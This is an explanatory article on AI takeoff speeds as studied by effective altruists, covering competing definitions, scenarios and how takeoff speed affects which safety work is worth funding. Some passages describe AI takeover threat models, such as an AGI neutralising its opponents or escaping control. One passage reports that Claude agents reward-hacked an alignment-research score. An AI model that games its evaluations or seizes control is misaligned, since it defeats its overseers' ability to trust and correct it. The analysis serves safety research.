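# AI takeoff speeds as a research interest among effective altruists

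## What the takeoff-speed question asks

AI takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and how quickly the world changes as it does. Researchers have argued about it since the 2000s. Many of them belong to or work alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing good that achieve the most per unit of money or effort. Its members group problems into broad cause areas, such as global health, farmed animal welfare, pandemics and risks from AI, and give money and careers to the ones where they think more work would help most.

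Many effective altruists give AI high priority because they regard it as an existential risk, meaning a danger that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Discussions of takeoff centre on two milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in almost every field. People disagree about exactly what counts as either, which is much of the reason takeoff is hard to define.

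### Takeoff, timelines and continuity

Timelines are forecasts of when a milestone such as AGI will arrive, while takeoff speed is how quickly superintelligence follows AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 could expect superintelligence a month later or thirty years later. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, makes the same distinction.

The distinction matters more now than it used to. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, recalls that a decade ago people argued over whether AGI was more than a century away or perhaps only twenty years. Today even people who worry little about AI often expect AGI within ten years. In Cotra's view, they still disagree with the worried about takeoff, because they believe AI will take a very long time to change the physical world after AGI arrives. Cotra adds that people who expect AGI within a year or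 two often mean a weaker system, so part of their long takeoff is the time between weak "AGI" and a strong version.

Timelines and takeoff speed are distinct but related. Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), modelled both. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he found that if AGI is easy to build, and so arrives sooner, takeoff also tends to be faster. But for a given difficulty of building AGI, his full *Takeoff speeds report* associates a faster takeoff with a later AGI, because the weaker systems before AGI did less to speed up research.

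Continuity is separate from speed. Progress is continuous if it roughly follows the path one would have predicted from past progress, and discontinuous if it jumps off that path. CeSIA describes continuity as a measure of surprise. Fast progress can still be continuous, just as a steep slope can be smooth, so it is a mistake to use "fast" and "discontinuous" interchangeably, as people often do. Scott Alexander, writing about Davidson's model on the blog Astral Codex Ten, used the face of Mount Everest as an example. Every point on it is close in height to the points a millimetre away, but you still would not want to ski down it. *Continuity assumptions*, a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, notes that a cliff looks like a step from far enough away, though up close it is only a very steep slope.

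Cotra and Piper estimate in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce by 100,000. If those AIs did AI research, they might produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year, even if AI progress were continuous.

Katja Grace, who has studied discontinuities in past technologies, measures a discontinuity by how many years of ordinary progress arrive at once. Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), which collects about a dozen competing definitions, defines a takeoff as continuous if it roughly matches what extrapolation from past progress would have predicted. The weakness of this definition is its reliance on extrapolation. Someone in 1800 who projected the eighteenth century forward would have badly underestimated the nineteenth, even though the industrial revolution took generations.

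### The main definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the debate's vocabulary, measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, gives his three categories as a fast takeoff lasting minutes to days, a moderate one lasting months or years, and a slow one lasting decades or centuries. He set a high threshold for superintelligence, which Barnett quotes as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". Bostrom's definition tracks the ability of machines over calendar time after they have matched people, and does not refer to the economy. Cotra objects that both endpoints are vague, and that it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence is without naming the feats it should be able to perform.

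Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord start takeoff at roughly the same point, near-human AI, and end it either when AI far exceeds humans in almost all areas or when AI does almost all economically productive work. They call takeoff fast if it takes months or less, and slow if it takes years or decades. The second endpoint could come much later than the first, because a superintelligence might run in one company's data centre while people still did nearly all the world's paid work.

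In a 2018 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that the real disagreement was about what happens before superintelligence. He proposed a test based on total world economic output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. He expected a slow takeoff, and he also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

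Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. As of 2019, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the latest doubling of world output had taken about 19 years. The test is therefore whether output doubles over four years, already much faster than recent growth, before it doubles in one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for past cases in which output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Going back to 10,000 BC, it found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a second, less certain, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The industrial revolution was not such a case, so by Christiano's standard it was a slow takeoff.

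Davidson wanted to measure the approach to AGI more directly. His takeoff runs from the point at which AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point at which it could readily automate all of them. Each part of that needs unpacking:

- A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does. A plumber working out what is wrong with a boiler is doing one.
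- Tasks count in proportion to what people earned by doing them in 2020.
- "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.
- "Automate" means that there are also enough chips to run enough copies to replace everyone doing the task. One brilliant system that nobody can afford to copy automates very little.

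Davidson says the 20% threshold is a judgement call. A single success such as self-driving vehicles could meet a 5% threshold, while AI might already be transforming the world by the time it reached 50%. At 20%, AI could add something like $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion, since roughly half of world output pays for labour. Davidson measures the period leading up to AGI, whereas Bostrom measures the period that starts there. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thinks the larger disagreement is about how long the world spends with AI that falls short of human level but already matters enormously.

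Cotra measures takeoff speed by progress in physical technology, in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. The question is how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past twenty years, these fields would make in each calendar year if AI became able in 2028 to do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers.

On the classic fast view, the answer stays low for some months while AI improves its own software, then rises sharply until centuries of technological progress happen in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, it climbs more gradually because AI has to automate factories and chip-making before the feedback starts, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within a few years. People who expect no takeoff think the answer will stay modest. This measure avoids confusion over what "AGI" means because everyone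 starts from the same supposition about what AI can do.

Barnett lists other measures. Tobias Baumann, for instance, would track how fast autonomous AI systems' share of economic activity rises, which avoids any single threshold called "human-level". The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes capabilities takeoff, which concerns what AI can do, from impact takeoff, which concerns what it does to the world, and each of these measures tracks one or the other. Regulation might make impact takeoff slower than capabilities takeoff by keeping very capable AI out of the economy for decades. It might also make impact takeoff more sudden, by holding AI's effects near zero until a system that nobody controls takes power all at once.

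### Two invented histories

In the first scenario, AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of 2027 and all of them by the start of 2030. Superintelligence follows eleven months later. Companies put each generation of AI to work as it appears, so world output doubles between the start of 2027 and the start of 2031, grows by 40% in 2031, and doubles again within 2032. Progress in physical technology speeds up in stages.

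In the second scenario, AI is only a useful tool until January 2029, when one company's systems start taking over its research. They go from doing 20% of the research tasks to doing all of them by April, and reach superintelligence by July. World output grows 3% that year, as usual. In 2030 the superintelligence's new factories start up, and world output doubles within twelve months.

| Measure | First history | Second history |
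|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: human-level AI to superintelligence | 11 months ("moderate") | 3 months ("moderate") |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, first ending | 11 months (fast) | 3 months (fast) |
| Christiano: does a four-year doubling of output come before a one-year doubling? | Yes (slow) | No (fast) |
| Davidson: 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 3 years | 3 months |
| Cotra: years of physical progress per calendar year | 3 in 2030, 15 in 2032 | 1 in 2029, several hundred in 2030 |

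Bostrom's categories do not distinguish between the two histories, although living through them would be very different. Nearly all the differences between them arise before AGI or outside the laboratory. This is a good reason to prefer the later definitions, at least for anyone who wants to know how much warning the world would get.

The first history is slow by Christiano's test, yet its takeoff lasts only three years by Davidson's measure. Whether it counts as slow also depends on how one reads Christiano's test. The *Takeoff speeds report* restates the test as a ratio between one doubling time and the next, and calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. The first history begins by going from a 19-year doubling to a four-year one, a ratio of nearly 5, so on this reading it also contains a fast takeoff. The four doublings between 1100 and 1913 all had ratios between 2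 and 3, and every doubling since has had a ratio below 2.

### Is output the right thing to watch?

Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of AI Impacts' search for precedents and later the founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks economic output is a poor guide to takeoff. He argues that people should care about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. More capable AI would cause both growth and the point of no return, but the two might depend on different capabilities and follow them after different delays. AI can't speed up the world economy until it is cheap, companies have built factories, and regulators have agreed. But a single very expensive system might be enough to win a political struggle, or just to persuade the authorities that its critics are paranoid.

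He gives an example of each kind of mismatch. In the first, an AGI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, which is too expensive to transform the economy, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents quickly. Output might still double over four years before it first doubled in one year, so Christiano's test would classify a sudden takeover as "slow". In the second, weaker AI alarms everyone for years, but deployment lags so badly that economic growth jumps from 3% to 300% when AI is finally deployed widely. The test would classify this as "fast", though the world had plenty of warning.

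Kokotajlo also made a weaker argument from history, which his main argument does not need. By 1700 Europeans directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, long before growth in world output accelerated around 1850. One respondent pointed out that the population of the United Kingdom grew by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, against 0.14% over the previous five centuries, so an observer in the leading country could have noticed the change well before 1850. Kokotajlo granted that the example supported him less than he had thought.

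He would define takeoff speed by five conditions instead of by output. He would call a takeoff slower the more it meets these conditions before the point of no return: small failures come before catastrophic ones, the important AI systems differ from one another, many people are worried, progress is spread over many projects, and the world has already become visibly strange. He admits that nobody could settle a bet on this definition, but he would rather make it more precise than use output, which he thinks is a precise measure of the wrong thing.

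Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects a sudden takeoff, takes the complaint further. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange between the two, he says he expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone, so no year of explosive growth would appear in the statistics. He is willing to count an AI consuming the solar system as the first one-year doubling, and is sure that, if so, no four-year doubling would come before it.

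Output still has several advantages as a measure. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that it correlates with military power, technological progress and the total productive capacity of civilisation. Since world growth would probably be steady or slow without AI, people could reasonably credit AI with a large acceleration. Christiano's defence of output came up again when EA Forum readers discussed *heretical thoughts on ai*, an essay by Eli Dourado that doubts AI will do much for growth. Christiano calls faster growth "a good barometer for other transformative effects", including large military advantages. Output also has a longer historical record than any of the other measures.

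Davidson acknowledges the main limits of using output as a measure: economic signs may appear long after dangerous abilities do, and physical inputs can hold output down however much cognitive labour is available. In his growth model, with equipment and technology held fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold. He therefore leads with measures of ability and gives output figures alongside them, which seems the sensible order. Output is useful for checking afterwards what sort of takeoff took place, and for stating a forecast precisely enough that it can be proved wrong. It is much less useful as a warning, because in the second history above, the growth figures for 2029 would have looked entirely normal.

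### Why "slow" misleads

Few people who predict a "slow takeoff" mean that it will leave time to get used to the change, which is how most people would understand "slow". Davidson's median estimate for AI to go from 20% of tasks to 100% is about three years, which Bostrom would have classed as moderate. Barnett classifies the economist Robin Hanson's view as "slow" because Hanson doubts that one project will get far ahead of the rest of the world, but Hanson also thinks AI could make the economy double every few months.

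Christiano argued that AI has a larger impact sooner if takeoff is slow, because weaker systems change the world before superintelligence exists, although the word "slow" suggests that the effects are further off. As Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten, if the slow and fast curves reach superintelligence on the same date, the slow curve is higher until then. Yudkowsky, in the exchange with Christiano, called this framing disingenuous. He objected that the date of superintelligence is not fixed, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to come later. Each is right given his starting point, since Christiano was counting back from superintelligence and Yudkowsky was counting forward from the present.

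*slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, proposes replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". Its author had long taken "slow takeoff" to mean a longer wait, and feared that policymakers would too. According to the post, a smooth takeoff might well finish earlier, since AI would start helping to build AI sooner. Commenters quickly objected that a takeoff can be smooth and still be over in a year. One commenter noted that "slow" means more than ten years to some people and more than six months to others, and preferred to name a starting point and an end point and give the time between them.

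Writers still use the old terms. In most current writing, a fast takeoff takes days to months and comes before weaker AI has transformed society, while a slow takeoff takes years, with weaker AI transforming society first.

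## How takeoff speed changes which safety work is worth doing

People who want to reduce the danger from AI have to choose projects before they know how takeoff will go. A project that would help a lot in a fast takeoff might be redundant in a slow one, because far more people would be working on the same problem by the time it mattered. Much of the argument over which projects to choose therefore depends on how much safety work other people will do, and when.

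### The case for preparing for a fast takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord begin with the advantages of a slow takeoff. Nobody yet knows what form advanced AI will take, so some current safety work will turn out to be about the wrong thing. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have time to see what the dangerous systems were going to look like and could aim their work accordingly. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this could make the work several times more valuable.

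A slow takeoff would also bring more people into safety work. Once the danger seemed imminent, public support for AI safety could match or exceed support for work on climate change. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that this might lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. Some research has to happen in sequence, so extra people can't always make up for lost years, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect the quantity of work to outweigh this. They add that a slow takeoff would probably leave several developers with comparable AI. That might preserve the existing balance of power for longer, though they are unsure whether it would be good overall.

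They conclude that people should push for a slow takeoff wherever they can, but that technical researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one. These aims are compatible, just as a city can train firefighters while trying to prevent fires. If takeoff is fast, very little safety work will ever be done, so each extra piece makes a noticeable difference. If it is slow, many more researchers, with a better understanding of the problem, would probably get the same results later anyway.

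### A worked example

Suppose takeoff has a 10% chance of being fast, and that safety work will total 100 researcher-years if takeoff is fast and 10,000 if it is slow. These numbers are invented, but the hundredfold gap is in line with Cotton-Barratt and Ord's guess.

To compare the two cases, we need to know how quickly the returns to extra work diminish. Cotton-Barratt argues that returns often grow with the logarithm of the resources invested. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 then helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. This makes sense when we don't know how hard a problem is. If solving it might take anywhere from ten to ten thousand researcher-years, each doubling of effort within that range adds about the same chance of solving it.

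If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, *x*, one extra researcher-year adds an amount proportional to 1/*x*. Multiplying by the probability of each case gives:

- Fast takeoff: 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.001
- Slow takeoff: 0.9 × 1/10,000 = 0.00009

The extra year is worth about 11 times more in the fast case, even after accounting for that case being nine times less likely. The two values are equal only if the chance of a fast takeoff drops to about 1%. So people can doubt that takeoff will be fast and still think they should prepare for it. Ord told the podcaster Wiblin in July 2026 that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which progress keeps accelerating, but he still favours hedging against AI that arrives early.

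The factor of 11 depends heavily on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt expects this assumption to fail at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher, and cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but followed a square root in young ones. With square-root returns, an extra year is worth an amount proportional to 1/√*x*, so the comparison becomes 0.1/10 against 0.9/100, or 0.01 against 0.009, and the fast case loses almost all of its advantage. Because AI safety is a young field, this is a serious reason not to rely on the factor of 11.

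### When the slow case wins

Work aimed at a fast takeoff is also worth less if a fast takeoff would end badly whatever anyone did. If an extra year did only a tenth as much good in a fast takeoff as the logarithmic rule implies, the advantage would shrink from a factor of 11 to 1.1. If it did less than an eleventh as much good, work aimed at a slow takeoff would be worth more.

A reader raised this point in the discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay, and the reply recommended only a modest adjustment. If researchers knew that the problem needed roughly 5,000 researcher-years, adding one more year to a total of 100 would be almost worthless, and they should work on the slow case. But they would have to understand the problem very well to know that, and the existing arguments about its difficulty are not that strong. As long as the difficulty could be almost anything, 100 researcher-years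 still has a reasonable chance of being nearly enough.

Early work could also be worth more in a slow takeoff than in a fast one if it leads to more work later. In an essay on the timing of work against existential risk, Ord estimates that an hour spent early on building a movement could well yield a hundred hours later. In the example, a year of work now that led to 100 more years of work in a slow takeoff would be worth 0.009, nine times its value in a fast one. The two values would be equal if each year of work now led to about 11 years later.

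*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares the value of work on AI arriving within two decades with work on AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. The same reasoning applies to takeoff speed, since a fast takeoff also reduces the total amount of work done. The paper's direct model assumes that work today does not affect how much others do. Using median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt assumed that early AI is 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that current work is 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that the later problem will receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so in this model work on early AI is about three times as valuable as work on later AI.

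In Cotton-Barratt's compounding model, increasing all the work done so far by 1% also increases every later total by 1%. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whatever the total, so scarcity no longer makes work on early AI more valuable. The model instead favours the problem with less work done so far, because a 1% increase there takes less work. The median estimate was that later AI had received three times as much work as early AI. Work on early AI is therefore worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as work on later AI. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies somewhere between the models. Only five to eight people supplied each estimate, and he warns that swapping one person's numbers for another's could reverse the conclusion.

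It is hard to measure how much early work compounds. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord recalls that ten years ago he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was then trying to found and which now has hundreds of practitioners. That growth would easily exceed the required 11 later years of work for each early one, but this field succeeded, and nobody keeps a list of those that never caught on. Growth rates for the effective altruism community suggest slower compounding. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the community's historical growth at 10–25% a year. A contribution growing at the same rate would take about 11 years to grow elevenfold at 25%, and about 25 years at 10%. Compounding therefore favours the slow case mainly if there is a long wait before takeoff begins.

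In the same note, Forethought gives researchers and funders different advice on preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. It thinks experienced researchers who can start now should probably concentrate on scenarios where AI research is fully automated by about 2027. It thinks funders should focus on scenarios nearer 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a couple of years. A slower takeoff would also give funders more time to hire AI workers of roughly human ability, without the delay of recruiting and training people.

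The value of safety work also depends on how useful it remains if the guess about takeoff speed is wrong. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* argues that work aimed at AI arriving soon usually stays useful if it arrives late, and that the reverse is less often true. Something similar probably holds for takeoff, since a safety method that works with little warning should still work with plenty, unless its designers saved time by assuming a kind of AI that nobody ends up building.

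### Decisions that change the speed

The example treats the 10% chance of a fast takeoff as fixed. That is reasonable for someone deciding which technical problem to work on, since the choice will hardly affect takeoff speed. But it is wrong for people whose decisions do affect the speed, such as those choosing which kinds of AI to develop. If they assume that takeoff will be fast, they ignore the value of anything that would slow it.

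To see how large this mistake can be, suppose that each tenfold increase in safety work adds ten percentage points to the chance of success. The slow case has a hundred times as much work, so its chance of success is 20 points higher. A decision that cut the probability of a fast takeoff from 10% to 9% would raise the overall chance of success by 0.2 points. Researchers preparing for a fast takeoff would have to add nearly 60 researcher-years to the original 100 to gain as much.

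Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrate this with neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. Such a system would probably be hard to understand and control, so anyone who assumed a fast takeoff would want to avoid it. But a system that is hard to understand might also be worse at improving itself. That would make a fast takeoff less likely, so someone choosing an overall direction might prefer it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also worry that too much talk about the power of self-improving AI could encourage people to build it.

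### Who does the research, and who notices the danger

Takeoff speed also affects who does most of the research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so people who already worry about existential risk will probably do most of the alignment research that ever gets done. They can pick an unsolved technical problem and try to solve it, as researchers in ordinary fields do.

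In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems appear first in weaker systems that can't threaten anyone's survival. Companies will work on those problems because their products depend on it. People who worry about existential risk then need to predict what will be obvious, to whom and when, so they can work on the parts that companies will neglect or leave too late.

Debate, for example, is a technique in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge the answer. If takeoff is fast, somebody has to invent debate and make it work. If takeoff is slow, companies will probably try simple versions of it on their own, and the useful early work is finding out where those versions fail.

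Weaker systems may not reveal the problems that matter, though. Companies train their systems until customers stop complaining, which removes the visible faults and leaves the ones nobody notices. A social media company will fix a feed that annoys people by chasing clicks, but it has much less reason to fix one that misleads nearly everyone in the same way, because nobody sees anything wrong. Commercial fixes may also be too narrow to help. Giving a self-driving car a slight preference for looking at street signs could make it safer, but would do nothing for the safety of a superintelligence.

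But people don't need to understand a problem fully to start worrying about it, and watching AI become more capable has already persuaded many of them. People with no particular concern about existential risk also already do most alignment research, if the term is defined broadly. The main disagreement is whether their work includes the research that will matter for much more capable systems, and a slow takeoff doesn't settle that.

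A slow takeoff might help by allowing more warning shots, which are visible but recoverable AI failures that alert people to a larger danger. A slide deck on Davidson's model, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, separates warnings about what AI can do from warnings about its risks. In a fast takeoff, fewer companies and governments get involved before the critical period because they see fewer demonstrations of what AI can do, and with fewer demonstrations of risk they agree less about the danger and coordinate worse. Planning for a world much like today's makes more sense if takeoff is fast, because in a slow one AI may have changed politics and the economy so much that a policy is out of date before anyone needs it.

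Even a slow takeoff might not give a clear warning. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, worry that if each advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious has begun. They suggest agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as AI automating half the labour of machine learning researchers. A trigger would be most useful in a slow takeoff, when there would be time to act on it.

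### Whether AI can do the research in time

The totals of 100 and 10,000 researcher-years include only human work, and AI could change both. If trustworthy AI systems did 1,000 researcher-years of safety work during a fast takeoff, the total there would be 1,100. An extra human year would then be worth about the same in either case, unless AI also added a great deal of work in the slow case. If AI multiplied both totals equally, the factor would still be 11.

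Cotra told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a growing role in safety work. In Wiblin's summary, once AI starts to automate AI research, the companies would move much of their AI labour from speeding up AI to protecting against it. At the time, none of them had committed to moving any particular share, and competition would pressure them to keep using that labour for faster progress.

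AI can already do some alignment research. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 far outperformed human researchers at finding ways for a weak AI model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap. They also found ways to raise their score without doing what the researchers wanted, which is known as reward hacking.

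In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had Claude work on common alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. Claude's best method for reducing deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

These research results make it hard to argue that useful AI help will come only after superintelligence. But both experiments gave the agents a score to improve, and Anthropic itself calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". There is no such score for whether a superintelligence would remain safe once it could escape human control. As a result, Cotra argues, people must either slow the work down by checking everything the AI does or risk giving it the power to take over.

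A faster takeoff makes the dilemma worse. In the faster of the two invented histories above, the leading company would have a huge supply of AI researchers and about six months to decide whether to believe them. Forethought also argues that many of the best ideas for controlling a powerful AI, which use weaker, trusted models to train and monitor it, will work less well if capabilities rise quickly.

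Safety research that needs five years of successive steps won't fit into a two-year takeoff, however many researchers join in. Ord is least certain about this consideration, and notes that examples from business suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most. If the added researchers are AIs that think faster than people, the steps may take less time, except those that involve training large models or persuading governments.

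Preparing for AI-run safety research is a good use of human time now. Researchers can collect data, write well-defined questions and develop better ways to check the AI's answers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that getting useful help from AI even a few months earlier could matter enormously when AI is improving fast. The case for preparing is strongest if takeoff is fast, because those months might be most of the time available.

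### Problems that can't wait for aligned AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that several important problems besides alignment can't wait for superintelligence, though the strength of their reasons depends on the speed of takeoff. The opposing view is that if AI can help with safety, perhaps it can also deal with everything else, so only alignment needs attention today. If alignment fails, AI takes over and nothing else matters, and if it succeeds, aligned superintelligence can solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning in some cases. For example, searching by hand for new drugs will help only until AI can do it much better.

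Some dangers arrive before the AI that could deal with them. For example, a small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country, and that group would then control any later superintelligence. A slow takeoff gives people more time to attempt this, but it also gives courts, journalists and rival governments more time to respond. In the appendix to *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the EA Forum version of Forethought's note, one author guesses that the risk of a coup in a dominant United States is 22% if AI research is fully automated by 2027, 10% by 2035 and 7% by 2045. The risk falls partly because takeoff would probably be slower at the later dates. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that preparing against coups is more urgent if takeoff is fast.

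Institutions also change slowly. Governments can spend years negotiating a treaty, and leaders serve terms of several years. In a six-month takeoff, almost everyone in power at the start would still be in power at the end, with whatever knowledge and advisers they already had. A takeoff lasting several years would leave time for an election and perhaps an emergency agreement. The slowness of institutions is the best reason MacAskill and Moorhouse give for acting early if takeoff is fast, but it is a much weaker reason if takeoff is slow.

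Other opportunities disappear as AI advances. Machine learning researchers could refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant space treaty has stood for almost 60 years. A fast takeoff may leave governments with only the rules in force when it starts, while a slow one would give them more chances to revise those rules, making today's precedents somewhat less important.

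The last reason is that rivals can bargain more easily before they know who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the United States and China agreeing in advance that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. This preference assumes that governments dislike risk, since a government that cared only about its average share would value the two equally. The agreement would also require promises that the winner could not break, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit would be very hard to arrange. The argument for bargaining early holds at either speed. A slow takeoff would leave more time to negotiate, but it might also reveal the likely winner years before superintelligence arrived.

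A reader discussing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on the EA Forum objected that the paper assumes superintelligence can be aligned or controlled, which nobody has established. Most of the other preparations help only if AI doesn't take over, so this uncertainty reduces their value but doesn't make them pointless. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 50% in a fast takeoff and 80% in a slow one, an equally effective reform would be worth 1.6 times as much in the slow case. Preparing for a fast takeoff would be worth more only if early preparation made enough extra difference there to outweigh both this gap and the lower probability of a fast takeoff. That is plausible for measures that take years to arrange and cost little, such as clearing civil servants to use the best AI models in sensitive work. It is much harder to show for a large programme that could start later if takeoff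 were slow.

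## The case for a fast takeoff

The case for a fast takeoff goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind.

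This argument doesn't specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. Suppose the first machine is 10% better than its designers, the next is 5% better than the first, and the gain halves each time after that. The machines keep improving forever, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. If each machine is instead 10% better than the last, the gains compound without limit, but the speed of takeoff still depends on whether each step takes a day or a decade. Later versions of the argument are mostly attempts to estimate the size and duration of each step.

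### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated self-improving AI in a long series of blog posts, with Hanson expecting gradual change and Yudkowsky expecting sudden change. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) then restated the question as one about returns on investment, asking how much intelligence an AI would gain by using its existing intelligence to improve itself.

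He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. A reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Had *k* reached 1.0006 without these delayed neutrons, each cycle would have been much shorter, and output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

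Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes for AI. In a "fizzle", each gain in ability needs exponentially more computing power, so the returns soon become negligible. In a "combustion", AI speeds up economic growth, but each system contributes only a small part of the total. In an "explosion", one AI gets back much more than it puts in, and its lead over everyone else grows.

Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion was likely, partly because of human evolution. Our ancestors' brains didn't need exponentially more time to evolve each substantial gain in ability. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He thought that by the time these quick gains ran out, the AI might be clever enough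 to design proteins, order them from a laboratory by email and use them to build molecular factories.

Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes another of Yudkowsky's arguments, which is that the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to science and nuclear weapons. Alexander ended up giving this argument little weight, because evolution was not selecting for science, while AI companies are trying to make their systems useful.

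The second argument is that AI could think much faster than people. A mind running a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Yudkowsky asked why such minds should still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer chips, just because human engineers did. This is a good argument against treating Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a law of nature. It is weaker as a forecast, because engineers also have to build things and wait for test results, which faster thinking doesn't speed up. Christiano's objection is about the period before AI reaches that point. He argues that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is good at it.

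Bostrom put the same idea into an equation in *Superintelligence*. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the "optimisation power" applied to improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. If the system does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, and faster still if recalcitrance falls.

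Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance could be low around human level because easy gains would remain. For example, the AI might read the whole internet, or its developers might buy it far more hardware. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6* objected that developers would have made these gains before the AI reached human level. This was a good prediction, because companies now train language models on internet text from the start. The same reader thought Bostrom's case therefore depended on a huge rise in optimisation power, and complained that he had given no numbers for it.

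### Software without new chips

The version of the argument that most people now defend is quantitative, and it addresses the most common objection to older versions, which is that better chips take years to design and manufacture. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if the stock of chips stayed fixed and AI improved only its software. They count almost everything except the chips as software, including the neural network's design, the training methods, the data, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary programs that lets a model use tools or split a job into steps.

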